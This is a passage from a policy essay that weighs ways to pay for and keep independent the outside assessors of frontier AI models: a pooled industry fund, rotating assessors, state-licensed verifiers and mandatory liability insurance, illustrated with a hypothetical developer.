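In the pool that Koivula and Tlaie propose, each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, and an independent non-profit would select and pay the assessors. Even the smallest contribution would pay for more than thirty projects the size of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, on the earlier estimate of $300,000 each. The formula is flawed because a developer that rents computing power instead of building data centres has little capital spending and would contribute much less. Koivula and Tlaie would also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money, so the companies would have some influence over the pool's early rules.

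Random assignment suits a market with hundreds of plants and many auditors, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and each would need weeks to learn a new company's systems. A lottery every two or three years, with some overlap between the old team and the new one, might work. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a milder version in which reviewers rotate after a set period, as the United Kingdom already requires for the auditors of listed companies.

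Legislators have pursued licensing further than any other remedy. Besides the federal and Californian bills, the Institute for Law and AI describes a pilot in Connecticut, where a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer in court without fully shielding it. Supporters expect competition between verifiers to raise standards, but it could just as easily lower them if developers choose the verifier, because the one most likely to approve a developer would attract the most clients. Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, yet they passed most of the offending plants.

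The institute prefers mandatory liability insurance, since insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. Suppose the law required Larkfield to carry $1 billion of cover. An insurer that thought there was a 1% chance a year of having to pay it all would charge at least $10 million a year. If weak tests persuaded it that the chance was 0.2% when it was really 1%, it would charge $2 million and lose an average of $8 million a year. Larkfield would still choose and pay its insurer, but the insurer would lose money by being too lenient. An insurer could also refuse cover until it had seen the test logs, and Larkfield couldn't release Heron without cover. This would give the insurer some power to demand access, which pooled funding and random assignment don't provide.

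Insurance works least well for the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. A catastrophe that did $200 billion of damage would cost the insurer the same $1 billion as a much smaller accident, so it would have no financial reason to care about the difference. Koivula and Tlaie see insurance as a useful addition, but warn that AI risks are too global and systemic for insurers to handle as they do car accidents, and that the incentive depends on strong liability laws. Claims would also be rare, so an insurer that underpriced Larkfield's risk could report profits for decades before anyone found out, and its managers, like Larkfield's, might have moved on by then.
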